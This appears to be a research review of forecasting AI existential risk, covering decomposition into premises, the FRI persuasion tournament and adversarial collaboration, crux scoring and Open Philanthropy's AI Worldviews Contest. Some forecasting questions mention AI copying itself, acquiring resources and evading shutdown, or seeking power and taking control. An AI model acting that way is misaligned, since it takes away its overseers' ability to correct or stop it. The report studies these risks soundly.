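The closest thing to a test is to compare the product of each superforecaster's premise probabilities with the total they stated. Seventeen of the 21 gave both as single figures above zero when working alone. All arithmetic in the table is this report's own.

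| Measure of spread | Products | Stated totals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest divided by lowest | 9.1 million | 7.5 million |
| Middle half of the answers | 0.04% to 0.5%, a factor of 12 | 0.1% to 5%, a factor of 50 |
| Variance of the logarithms | 18.0 | 19.3 |
| The same variance without Experts 1 and 8 | 5.1 | 3.9 |

The stated totals are more spread out than the products on two of these measures and less spread out on the other two. The differences come mainly from Experts 4, 9 and 10, whose stated totals were far above their products. Those higher totals increase the variance by moving the centre of the group further from the tiny answers of Experts 1 and 8. Without Experts 1 and 8, the products of Experts 4 and 10 are the lowest, so replacing those products with the higher stated totals reduces the variance.

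Experts 4 and 9 may also have misread the conditions on some premises. The table is therefore very weak evidence of how the 17 would have answered without seeing any premises.

### Why small differences multiply

If two people's answers differ by a factor of two on each of the six premises, as in the earlier example of 80% and 40%, their products differ by a factor of 64 when the same person is always higher. If each person is higher on three premises, the differences cancel and the products are equal. The table shows how often each result would occur if a coin toss decided who was higher on each premise (own arithmetic).

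| Premises on which each person is higher | Chance | Factor between the products |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 and 3 | 31% | 1 |
| 4 and 2 | 47% | 4 |
| 5 and 1 | 19% | 16 |
| 6 and 0 | 3% | 64 |

If a coin toss decided which of two people gave the higher probability for each premise, the products of their probabilities would be within a factor of four of each other 78% of the time. Larger gaps are more common when people give consistently high or consistently low probabilities, as some of the invited reviewers did.

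Splitting the question into premises widens the disagreement only if people's direct answers would have been closer together than their answers on the premises imply. If one person's probability is twice another's on each of six premises, their implied probabilities for the conclusion differ by a factor of 64. They might have differed by as much if someone had asked them about the conclusion directly.

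There is some reason to think they would have been. *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions* (Fischhoff, 1985) asked people to estimate directly the chance that three independent events would all happen. Fewer than half consistently rated the combination no more likely than its least likely event, and the group as a whole greatly overestimated its probability. Even those who were consistent in this way tended to overestimate the smallest probabilities.

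Experience with separate events may not stop people from overestimating the probability that they all happen. In an experiment reported in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities* (Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny, 2013), people with more of this experience gave estimates that tracked the true combined probabilities better but were still too high.

If people's direct estimates of unlikely combinations are too high, they will also tend to cluster. One person's beliefs might imply 1% and another's 0.001%, yet both might say "about 1%" when asked directly. Multiplying their answers on each premise would then show a 1,000-fold difference where the direct estimates showed none, and would describe their beliefs more accurately. Soares worried about the opposite error, that answering premise by premise produces estimates that are too low. Both errors could occur, and either would make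 the products lower than the direct estimates.

### Finding where people disagree

In the surveys, splitting the question into premises did help show where people disagreed. For example, Wallace and Anonymous 1 both gave totals of about 2%, so without their estimates for each premise they would seem to agree.

But a premise can show where two people disagree without showing why. None of the six premises covers whether dangerous motives would become visible during training, so Garfinkel and Carlsmith's disagreement about that appeared only in their written exchange.

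Work on AI forecasters suggests that a list of cruxes drawn up in advance can miss many of the questions on which forecasts end up differing. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) had language models forecast the same event repeatedly, including nine times for each of 59 college basketball games. For these games, the model that made the forecasts also tried to predict, from the same scouting reports, which questions they would disagree on. A model then compared the finished forecasts in pairs to find the questions on which they took different sides.

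The predicted cruxes matched the actual ones less often than they would have if the researchers had shuffled the labels at random. For a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, one predicted crux was whether free throws would be decisive, while an actual one was whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game. The instructions for predicting cruxes and for finding them were worded differently, which may explain part of the mismatch.

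Reber and colleagues compared forecasts even when they reached the same conclusion, since such forecasts can rest on opposite assumptions, as Wallace's and Anonymous 1's did. Nine forecasts of a game typically produced 28 distinct cruxes, and the number was still rising with each forecast added. People may be better than these models at predicting where they will disagree. Still, the result is a reason to look for further cruxes in the reviewers' written comments rather than assume that Carlsmith's six steps captured them all.

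### Experiments with quantities

The most detailed evidence on spread comes from estimates of quantities, not probabilities. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) recruited 280 people through a university newspaper and randomly assigned them to estimate quantities either directly or by estimating several parts and multiplying them. Six of the ten quantities were in the millions or billions, and the other four were below 5,000.

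In the table below, "spread" is the upper quartile of people's answers divided by the lower quartile, calculated for this report from the published logarithms. "Error" is the factor by which people's answers were typically too high or too low.

| Quantity | Spread, direct | Spread, split | Error, direct | Error, split |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Area of the US in square miles | 200 | 2.3 | 34 | 1.7 |
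| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 23 | 71 | 7.8 | 11 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 100 | 12 | 20 | 16 |
| Car accidents per year | 15 | 52 | 93 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 100 | 29 | 17 | 10 |
| World wheat production in bushels | 2,000 | 7.8 | 46 | 6.9 |
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin in inches | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Number of US presidents | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
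| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 10 | 140 | 4.9 | 47 |
| US bank failures in one year | 42 | 55 | 10 | 20 |

Splitting the question narrowed the spread of estimates for four of the six large quantities and reduced the error for five. Among the four small quantities, it widened the spread for three and increased the error for three. People agreed far more about athletic shoes when they estimated the parts, but their estimates were hardly any closer to the truth.

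MacGregor and Armstrong describe the gain in accuracy on the large quantities as roughly 20-fold, but they got that figure by subtracting one error factor from another. Splitting cut the median error factor from about 27 to about 8, an improvement of a little over threefold (own arithmetic). The typical error factor of 1.9 given for car accidents is also incompatible with a quarter of the split estimates being at least 20 times too low. Without the car accident problem, splitting cuts the median error factor from about 20 to 10.

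They had also reanalysed two earlier experiments, published in 1975 and 1988, and found a similar result. Splitting reduced the error on all nine problems with very large and uncertain answers, but gave no overall benefit on the other six.

In their account, splitting works when the parts are easier to estimate than the whole and the errors aren't all in the same direction. If two parts are each estimated 20% too high, multiplying them gives a result 44% too high. The estimate of Argentine immigration went badly partly because one step required estimating the US population, which the typical person got wrong by a factor of about two.

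People estimate numbers far from everyday experience, such as a wheat harvest of four billion bushels, better when they split them into parts. The same might be true of a probability of one in a million. MacGregor and Armstrong suggest that very small numbers could count as extreme too, but they tested none. It also isn't obvious that Disempowerment is easier to judge than the overall risk. MacGregor and Armstrong advise forecasters to compare the spread of direct and split estimates before choosing a method, but the Carlsmith surveys don't allow that comparison.

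### Experiments with probabilities

Experiments on splitting up probability judgements have had mixed results, and most concern events that are not especially rare. *The consistency, coherence and calibration of holistic, decomposed and recomposed judgemental probability* (Wright, Saunders and Ayton, 1988) is the closest in form to Carlsmith's method. It asked 36 people to forecast real events, then combined their separate and conditional probabilities into forecasts of compound events. The combined forecasts were no better than direct ones at matching how often events happened or at distinguishing events that happened from those that didn't.

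*Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* reports a more favourable result from two experiments with graduate business students. They estimated probabilities for 32 general knowledge questions, both directly and by judging how likely the answer was if a related event was true and if it was false. The second method was more accurate, and its answers changed less when people repeated the questionnaire. If this kind of random variation also explains some of the spread between people, reducing it should bring their answers closer together. But general knowledge questions don't involve a long chain of unlikely steps.

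How the parts are recombined also matters. In April 2019, Gomez, Rios and colleagues asked 96 people in Spain three questions, such as whether Theresa May would call an election within 30 days (*Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition*, 2024). Each person first estimated the probability directly. They then estimated how likely success would have to be for May to act and how likely it actually was, before answering the original question again.

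The researchers combined the two middle answers using four formulas and scored the resulting forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). A strict formula, which predicted with certainty that May would act if her chance of success was high enough, did worse than people's direct answers. The three less strict formulas did better, though about half of their forecasts still scored worse than answering 50% every time.

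The success of the softer formulas is little evidence that they would work for rare catastrophes. One of them can't produce a probability below about 27% or above about 73%, whatever the inputs (own arithmetic). These limits protect people who know little from confident mistakes and make their forecasts more alike, but the formula would be useless for an event with a 1% chance, whereas Carlsmith's product can go that low.

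Most people in this experiment kept their original direct answer after estimating the parts. Those who changed it improved their Brier scores by an average of 0.05. Because no group answered twice without the exercise, the improvement might have come from a second chance to think.

A similar doubt applies to an experiment with AI forecasters. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) took 500 questions about events in late 2025 and had an AI agent write three to five subquestions for each. OpenAI's GPT-5 researched and forecast the subquestions, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro used the results to forecast the main question. With subquestions, the Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132, and it was better in 94.4% of random resamplings of the data, just short of the usual 95% standard.

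Gemini 3 Pro used the subquestions as extra evidence instead of multiplying their probabilities together. The research for them took place two days after the research for the main questions. The improvement may therefore come from more research or slightly newer information, rather than from dividing the problem.

### A test that could answer the question

A proper test would use forecasters who had not seen Carlsmith's estimates. Everyone would read the same description of APS systems and the same arguments, with the probabilities removed. The organisers would randomly assign them to estimate the six premises, the three-premise version or the whole scenario in one step. The one-step question would have to describe exactly the event in which all six premises hold by the same deadline. Forecasters answering it would need to spend as long writing out their reasons as the others spend on the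 premises, so that extra thought couldn't explain the result.

Respondents should not see the product of their probabilities before giving a final answer. To catch people who misread conditional probabilities, the survey could ask how many of 1,000 futures remain after each premise. The organisers would compare the spread of the totals between groups, using both the range of the middle half and the variance of the logarithms. If the logarithms roughly follow a bell curve, about 66 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a halving of the variance (own arithmetic). A few extreme answers like Expert 8's would raise the number needed. Good Judgment's first round had 21 people in total.

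Another group could test whether these premises are the real source of disagreement by breaking the argument into its own steps. The organisers could then check whether the group's members disagree on the same points, and whether settling one of those points would change their overall estimates.

Measuring accuracy requires questions that resolve sooner, such as those about short-range events that require several unlikely steps. It also requires many questions, since only about five of 500 events with a 1% chance each would happen. Bosse and colleagues have made large sets practical by having AI agents write and resolve 1,499 questions, but 29% of those resolved "yes", so the agents would have to write questions about much rarer events.

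## Did argument between sceptics and worried experts bring them closer?

The two sides moved only a little closer, and some of that movement had nothing to do with the arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) twice brought together people who disagreed about AI risk. In its 2022 tournament, few of them changed their minds. In a smaller project in 2023, the worried group's median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. In both projects, participants estimated the risk directly instead of using Carlsmith's six premises.

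### The 2022 tournament

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, superforecasters and experts on various dangers forecast the chances of catastrophe and extinction by 2100 and answered dozens of shorter-range questions. They made initial forecasts, wrote down their reasons and exchanged written comments with teammates. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, bonuses went to people who wrote persuasive rationales and predicted other participants' forecasts well. The organisers could therefore pay these bonuses without waiting until 2100.

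The AI figures below come from *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024). In the two AI rows, "experts" means AI experts only. In this tournament, a catastrophe does not have to end humanity or ruin its future.

| Median forecast for 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
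| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The AI experts' median probability was nearly six times the superforecasters' for catastrophe and about eight times for extinction (own arithmetic). Few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants and despite the bonuses. Yet the people most and least worried about AI agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-term questions.

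People who estimated a high risk from AI also tended to estimate high risks from pandemics and nuclear war. Part of the disagreement may therefore reflect how dangerous people think the world is in general. Similarly, some of Carlsmith's reviewers leaned high or low on nearly every premise.

Critics thought the tournament was a poor test of whether argument could change people's minds. Rosenberg and colleagues quote the blogger Scott Alexander, who suspected that many participants had barely encountered the argument that AI could cause extinction, and needed more than a couple of months to discuss it alongside a dozen other questions. Peter McCluskey, a participant, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. The researchers reply that their experts included well-published AI researchers from leading laboratories.

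In comments on the announcement, participants also described practical problems. One usually waited more than a week for feedback and had forgotten the details of the question by then. This person described their teammates as "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames". Another wanted calls instead of comment threads, and a third wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn.

About 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One commenter suggested that the experts who remained were unusually open to unorthodox ideas, and so perhaps to arguments about extinction. If so, their median overstates what experts in general believe. The organisers had warned that the people who signed up were not a representative sample.

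How the organisers asked for probabilities may matter even more. In a survey of the public, people who answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", gave extinction risks about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An FRI employee, speaking personally, called the size of the effect surprising but expected it to be smaller in the tournament, because most experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even if the effect were a thousand times smaller, answers in the two formats would still differ by a factor of a thousand. Most answers on Carlsmith's premises are ordinary percentages, but some overall estimates are far below 1%. People giving those estimates may mean "extremely unlikely" and pick a number that fits the format.

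### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried participants

FRI designed the follow-up partly to answer these complaints. It was an adversarial collaboration, a format in which opponents must describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. It ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023.

The sceptical group consisted of nine superforecasters and two experts. All had put the chance of human extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had written good rationales. The worried group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI, and the organisers expected each of them to put the chance above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some of the worried group.

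FRI paid participants by the hour, for up to ten hours a week. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. The two groups debated on a forum, and every two weeks each participant had a one-to-one call with someone from the other group. The sceptics also read essays making the case for concern and could question specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency.

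The project defined existential catastrophe more narrowly than Carlsmith did. It counted only extinction or a collapse that keeps world output below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million for at least a million years. If AI systems took permanent control but left billions of people alive, Carlsmith's last two premises could both hold without this question resolving "yes".

| Probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Sceptics, start | Sceptics, end | Worried, start | Worried, end |
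| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

The gap in percentage points between the two groups' medians shrank by a fifth, and the ratio between them fell from 250 to about 167. The ratio between the means stayed at about 52 (own arithmetic). These ratios are much larger than the tournament's because FRI chose people from opposite ends of the debate. Even so, the least worried member of the worried group finished at 2.4% and the most worried sceptic at 2%.

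Six worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six attributed this to the public and political reaction to AI after the release of GPT-4, which they would have seen without joining the project. A fourth, partly because of the discussions, put more weight on AI taking over without killing everyone. The question didn't count that outcome, so this person may have been just as worried as before.

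Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error. One doubled an estimate after seeing that most people had gone higher. Another, who had started at one in 100 million, noticed that events over the next seven years had perhaps a 50% chance of changing that forecast, almost certainly upwards. Because someone who expects to raise a forecast later should raise it now, this sceptic raised it to one in a million.

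One sceptic, whose direct estimate was 0.2%, had also answered a series of questions from Carlsmith and found that the answers implied about a hundredth of that figure. The sceptic had been deliberately "hedging up", and halved the direct estimate to 0.1%. This is a single case, but it suggests that some direct estimates include an allowance for the person's whole picture being wrong.

Rosenberg and colleagues think the two groups understood each other, because each could summarise the other's best arguments in a survey at the end. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' account of the worried position left out the first argument on the worried group's own list, that survival requires many things to go right. Soares had made the same argument against Carlsmith. The sceptics' main argument was the reverse, that extinction requires many things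 to go wrong. If they had not understood the worried group's version, they had missed a large part of the dispute.

The project is good evidence that two months of serious discussion can fail to bring sceptics and worried experts closer together. It is weaker evidence about argument in general, because FRI chose sceptics who had already spent months in the tournament without being persuaded and still put the risk below 1%.

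### Finding and scoring the cruxes

Participants and organisers collected about 250 ideas for cruxes, mostly events that might happen by 2030. The organisers turned the best into 33 questions to forecast in ten minutes each and four to forecast in about an hour each. For each question, participants estimated the chance of a "yes" and the chance of existential catastrophe given a "yes". The researchers used these answers and each participant's overall estimate of the chance of catastrophe to calculate the chance of catastrophe given a "no".

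Suppose Alice gives catastrophe a 20% chance. She thinks a crux has a 35% chance of resolving "yes", which would raise her estimate to 28%. To be consistent, she must lower her estimate from 20% to 15.7% if it resolves "no", because 35% of 28% plus 65% of 15.7% is 20%.

The *value of information* measures how much Alice expects to learn from the answer. Writing C for a "yes" on the crux and U for catastrophe, it is:

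P(C) × D(P(U given C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U given not C), P(U))

Here D(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)), which is zero when the new probability p equals the old probability q and grows as they move apart. With base-10 logarithms, Alice's crux scores 0.0045. Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would score 0.217, so the crux scores about 2% as much as certainty would.

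A second score, the *value of discrimination*, measures how much closer two people can expect to be once they learn the answer. It compares their current disagreement with their average disagreement afterwards, again on a logarithmic scale. Since the two may disagree about how likely a "yes" is, the researchers combine their probabilities using the geometric mean of odds. A negative score means that learning the answer would probably increase their disagreement.

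The table gives each group's median answers to some of the questions, all of which have a 2030 deadline. METR is an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities.

| Question | Worried: chance of "yes" | Worried: risk if yes / no | Sceptics: chance of "yes" | Sceptics: risk if yes / no |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
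| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| The tournament's median superforecaster gives AI extinction at least 5% | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Top superforecasters expect technology capable of causing extinction by 2100 | 40% | 25% / 25% | 20% | 0.75% / 0.19% |
| Developers try to disable a costly AI system after it seeks power | 30% | 30% / 17.8% | 5% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
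| AI solves one of a list of famous mathematical problems | 10% | 20% / 23.8% | 20% | 0.12% / 0.1% |

Answering the METR question would be expected to bring the groups closer than answering any other. It was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one worried participant, counting its ten-minute and one-hour versions together. For the median pair, the answer would be expected to remove about 5% of the disagreement.

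That pair, under the aliases Blake and Yael, were a sceptic at 0.2% and a worried expert at 22.9%. A "yes" would raise Yael's forecast to 30.5% and a "no" would lower it to 19.4%, while Blake's would hardly change. Their combined probability of a "yes" is about 22%, so by my calculation the gap between them would shrink on average from 22.7 points to about 21.7. Rosenberg and colleagues give 21.48, apparently because they applied their logarithmic score of 5.35% to a gap in percentage points.

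A "no" would bring the two closer by reassuring Yael, not by moving both towards the middle, and a "yes" would widen the gap between them in percentage points. For the group medians, however, a "yes" would narrow the ratio, because the sceptics' estimate would rise tenfold while the worried group's stayed at 25%. The sceptics thought a "yes" very unlikely, so it adds little to the expected change.

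No single question could have narrowed the disagreement very much, so five per cent is a better result than it sounds. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of raising that estimate to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. The researchers add that if people knew of a single question likely to settle most of their disagreement, they would already disagree less. The researchers didn't ask how people would respond to several answers together, so the combined effect of the cruxes could be much larger.

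The question about alignment researchers was the most divisive. Two of the five researchers it names, Soares and Nanda, had reviewed Carlsmith's report. If at least three of the five halved their estimates, the worried group's median would fall to 6%, but the median sceptic wouldn't change their estimate. Both groups responded most to changes of mind among people who reasoned as they did. This may not be tribalism, because when someone whose judgment you trust changes their mind, it is a sign that they have seen good evidence.

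Many popular topics scored zero for the median person in both groups, including whether the United States would require testing before deployment and whether its economy would grow by 4% a year. A longer-range question, whether world output would grow by more than 15% in some year by 2070, mattered a great deal to the worried group. Ten participants thought such growth would raise the risk, eight thought it would lower it and four expected no effect. Some saw it as a sign that people could control powerful AI, and others saw it as a sign of how powerful AI had become.

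Most of the cruxes resolve in 2030, although some could resolve "yes" earlier. Both groups said an AI solution to one of the mathematical problems would barely change their estimates, and a panel would first have to decide whether AI had found the key parts of the proof. An attempt to disable a power-seeking system would change the estimates more, especially the worried group's.

People may not react as they predicted, however. The worried participants mostly expected new AI policies to make little difference to their estimates, yet several lowered them during the project because politicians had started paying attention. Their conditional forecasts also changed with more thought. After ten minutes, they estimated that two escalating disasters caused by AI would raise the risk to 37%, but after about an hour on nearly the same question, they put it at 17%, below their starting estimate. The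 researchers acknowledge both problems, and warn that with 11 people in each group, much of the ranking of cruxes could be due to chance.

### Agreement over a thousand years

Both groups expected AI to outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the worried group. Their forecasts were also much closer when the question covered more kinds of harm, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and very low human well-being, whether caused by misuse of AI or by AI itself.

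| Median probability of at least one of these outcomes | Worried | Sceptics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the next 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

Rosenberg and colleagues describe this as agreement over a longer period and a broader set of harms. Most of the agreement seems to come from the broader set of harms. Before 2100, the ratio between the groups' forecasts is about 167 for existential catastrophe but only 4.6 for the broader set. Extending the period to 1,000 years reduces it to 1.3 (own arithmetic).

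The sceptics were therefore also concerned about AI, and one of them regarded even a 1% risk as high. But the two groups can agree that something will probably go badly wrong within a thousand years and still disagree about what to do this decade. They may also expect different things to go wrong. The worried experts' median probability of AI *intentionally* causing extinction by 2100 was 12%, while the sceptics' was about 0.02%.

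The two groups also disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The worried group's median date was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Sceptics expected some important tasks to need people long after AI could do most mental work. They thought AI's physical abilities would lag behind, and gave a 20% chance that by 2100 people would have developed powerful AI but not widely deployed it.

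### Why the gap remained

Rosenberg and colleagues trace the remaining disagreement to four questions. How long will AI take to far exceed humans in every relevant area? How often will AI systems develop goals that could lead to extinction? Will killing everyone remain difficult even for advanced AI? How well will society respond to danger?

These points correspond only loosely to Carlsmith's premises. AI systems' goals bear mainly on Alignment Difficulty, while society's response bears on both High-Impact Failures and Disempowerment. The difficulty of killing everyone matters less for Carlsmith's argument, since people can lose control without dying. It mattered a great deal in this project but can't explain most of the gap between the groups. When the researchers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the median was still 32% among the worried experts and 1%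 among the sceptics.

The researchers saw a more general difference in outlook behind these questions. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and complicated predictions usually fail, while the worried participants started from what happened to other species when humans arrived. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that humanity would die out or that it would survive alongside something much smarter.

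The worried group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI)'s summary objected that this is a difference in outlook only if the group reasons the same way about other subjects. If it does so only for AI, it may be making an exception for a favourite idea. Another reader suggested that anyone predicting a break with history has to offer a theory, however they usually reason, while their opponents can just point to the past. FRI lists as an open question whether the same difference would appear in other debates, and until someone checks, "different worldviews" describes the remaining disagreement more than it explains it.

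### A tree instead of a chain

The adversarial collaboration scored each crux separately. FRI's conditional trees project instead orders questions into a tree of conditional probabilities, using AI experts' forecasts to make the tree as informative as possible about AI risk. Some of the experts' suggestions also became candidate cruxes for the adversarial collaboration.

In principle, such a tree starts with the question whose answer is expected to change the risk estimate most. The possible answers form a "yes" branch and a "no" branch. Each branch continues with the question that is most informative there, which can differ between the two, until further questions add little. Every path ends with a probability of catastrophe.

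A worried participant with the alias Riley gave numbers that could form the first level. Riley put the METR question at 55%, with a 35% risk of catastrophe after a "yes" and 23.9% after a "no". Suppose the next question on the "yes" branch is whether governments respond strongly, with invented answers of 40% for a strong response, a 20% risk if it comes and a 45% risk if it doesn't. Out of 1,000 futures (own arithmetic):

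| Path | Futures | Catastrophes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR "yes", strong response | 220 | 44 |
| METR "yes", no strong response | 330 | 148.5 |
| METR "no" | 450 | 107.5 |
| All paths | 1,000 | 300 |

The probabilities of catastrophe along all the tree's paths add up to Riley's original 30%. More than a third of that total comes from paths where the answer to the METR question is "no". Carlsmith's chain multiplies the probabilities along a single path, so it doesn't count a future as a catastrophe if the answer at any step is "no". The tree's questions only have to be useful signs of catastrophe, not necessary conditions for it.

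A tree therefore avoids the error of leaving out routes to catastrophe that don't pass through every premise. But each path still ends in a direct estimate, and people can disagree as much about these estimates as they did about the original question. The adversarial collaboration suggests that no single tree would suit everyone, because the most informative questions for the sceptics were largely different from those for the worried group.

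Trees also require more estimates: six premises need six probabilities, whereas a full tree with six yes-or-no questions on every path has 64 endpoints, each needing its own. Rosenberg and colleagues concede that forecasters get little feedback on conditional forecasts and that nobody knows how accurate these are. They discarded 13 answers in their own project, about 2%, as logically inconsistent, even though those questions had only one condition each.

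## What did Open Philanthropy's AI Worldviews Contest add?

The contest produced some good arguments against the case for worry but barely changed the judges' views. It also made public how much the judges disagreed. Assuming AGI arrives by 2070, their probabilities of existential catastrophe ranged from about 5% to about 50%.

### The Future Fund's prize

The idea for the contest came from the Future Fund, the FTX-backed fund that had also started the superforecasting project. In September 2022, *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, by Nick Beckstead, Leopold Aschenbrenner and colleagues, offered up to $1.5 million for work that changed the fund's mind about AI. They thought the fund's views depended on difficult judgment calls that had received too little scrutiny, and that better answers could redirect hundreds of millions of dollars.

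| Claim | Fund's probability | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Losing control of AGI causes an existential catastrophe, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by January 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by January 2100 | 60% | 30% | not offered |

The probabilities were Beckstead's own, and he meant them as odds at which he would bet either way. He found Carlsmith's premise probabilities pretty reasonable and the overall probability perhaps somewhat low. If someone convinced him that the premise probabilities should be much higher or lower, he would probably change his own figure.

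Carlsmith's equivalent figure is about 8%, very close to the 7% that would have won someone half a million dollars, but it assumes only APS systems and so isn't directly comparable with Beckstead's 15%. Moving from 15% to 7% divides the odds by about 2.3, and moving to 35% multiplies them by about 3 (own arithmetic). Carlsmith's reviewers differed from each other by much larger factors.

The fund also planned to have Good Judgment choose a panel of superforecasters, who could recommend prizes for entrants the fund had passed over. But FTX filed for bankruptcy and the fund's staff resigned. Beckstead added a note saying the prizes would very probably never be paid, and suggested that entrants send their work to Open Philanthropy instead.

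### The questions and the judges

In March 2023, Open Philanthropy announced a smaller contest, with $225,000 for six winners. Open Philanthropy asked entrants to address one of two questions:

- How likely is it that someone develops AGI by January 1, 2043?
- If someone develops AGI by 2070, how likely is humanity to suffer an existential catastrophe because it loses control of an AGI system?

In the contest, AGI meant roughly AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at about the cost of a human. The first question was therefore a stricter version of Timelines, with an earlier deadline. The second combined much of what Carlsmith's other five premises cover into one step, but didn't require a trillion dollars of damage or set a deadline for the catastrophe.

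An anonymous panel of Open Philanthropy staff judged the essays. Two thirds of the score depended on whether an essay raised considerations that changed a judge's beliefs about either question, and one third on whether it clarified the concepts involved. So an essay could win without changing anyone's probability.

The judges' probabilities of AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10% to about 45%, which happen to be the Future Fund's two thresholds. An essay that moved the judge with the highest estimate down to 10% would only have brought that judge into agreement with the one with the lowest. The highest estimate of the probability of catastrophe was ten times the lowest, even though the judges worked for the same funder and its published research broadly represented their views.

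The superforecasters' team medians on very similar questions were 12% and 6%, both near the bottom of the judges' ranges. So some Open Philanthropy staff were about as sceptical as the typical superforecaster.

Thorstad, who had given the lowest total among Carlsmith's reviewers, objected to the choice of judges. In the comments on Schukraft and Favaloro's *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (2023), he wrote that a foundation would ordinarily put one or two of its own members on such a panel and fill the rest with outside experts. He worried that a like-minded group would mostly confirm what it already believed. Schukraft shared the concern about groupthink but replied that the contest was meant to change Open Philanthropy's thinking, and that outsiders would find it harder to represent its point of view.

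Both had a point, because they wanted the contest to do different things. Staff are the best judges of what changes their own minds, but a prize awarded on that basis is weak evidence that an argument is correct, particularly for readers who don't share the judges' starting assumptions.

Open Philanthropy received 135 entries. Schukraft's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* lists two first prizes of $50,000, two second prizes of $37,500 and two third prizes of $25,000. Alex Bates won a third prize for an essay on uncertainty about each of the premises. The other five winners wrote about interest rates, evolution, deceptive alignment, reference classes and imitation learning.

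### Interest rates and the arrival of AGI

In *AGI and the EMH*, one of the first-prize essays, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used real interest rates, which are adjusted for inflation, to argue that investors were not expecting transformative AI within 30 to 50 years. EMH stands for the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect the available information.

People have less reason to save if they expect to be dead soon, or if they expect to be much richer. Either belief reduces the money available to borrowers and so raises interest rates. Economists summarise this in the Ramsey rule:

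r = ρ + σg

Here *r* is the real interest rate, ρ is how heavily people discount the future (partly because they might not live to see it), *g* is economic growth, and σ is how strongly people prefer steady consumption. If ρ is 1% and σ is 1, growth of 2% gives an interest rate of 3%. Growth of 30%, which some economists think AI could bring, gives 31%.

Chow and colleagues then allowed for uncertainty by giving transformative AI some chance of arriving each year. They assumed that its arrival would bring a 15% chance of human extinction, a figure they took from the Future Fund, and an 85% chance that growth would jump to 30% a year. They calculated how much this prospect should raise the interest rate on a 30-year loan.

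| Chance of transformative AI by 2043 | Rise in the 30-year real interest rate |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.5 percentage points |
| 20% | 1.1 percentage points |
| 45% | about 3 percentage points |

At the end of 2022, the actual 30-year interest rate in the United States was 1.6%. The model gives 2.8% even if transformative AI has no chance of arriving, and 5.9% if it has a 45% chance of arriving by 2043. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI is a long way off or investors are making a mistake worth perhaps $1 trillion in the market for US government bonds alone.

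The argument is much stronger against the most confident judges than against the others. With no AI, the model's rate is 1.2 points too high, which is more than the effect of a 20% chance by 2043 (own arithmetic). The actual rate also rose by two points during 2022, which Chow and colleagues thought probably had little to do with AI. With errors and movements that large, interest rates can't reliably distinguish a 10% forecast from a 20% one. But a 50% chance by 2032 should have raised rates by 6.5 points, which would be easy to detect.

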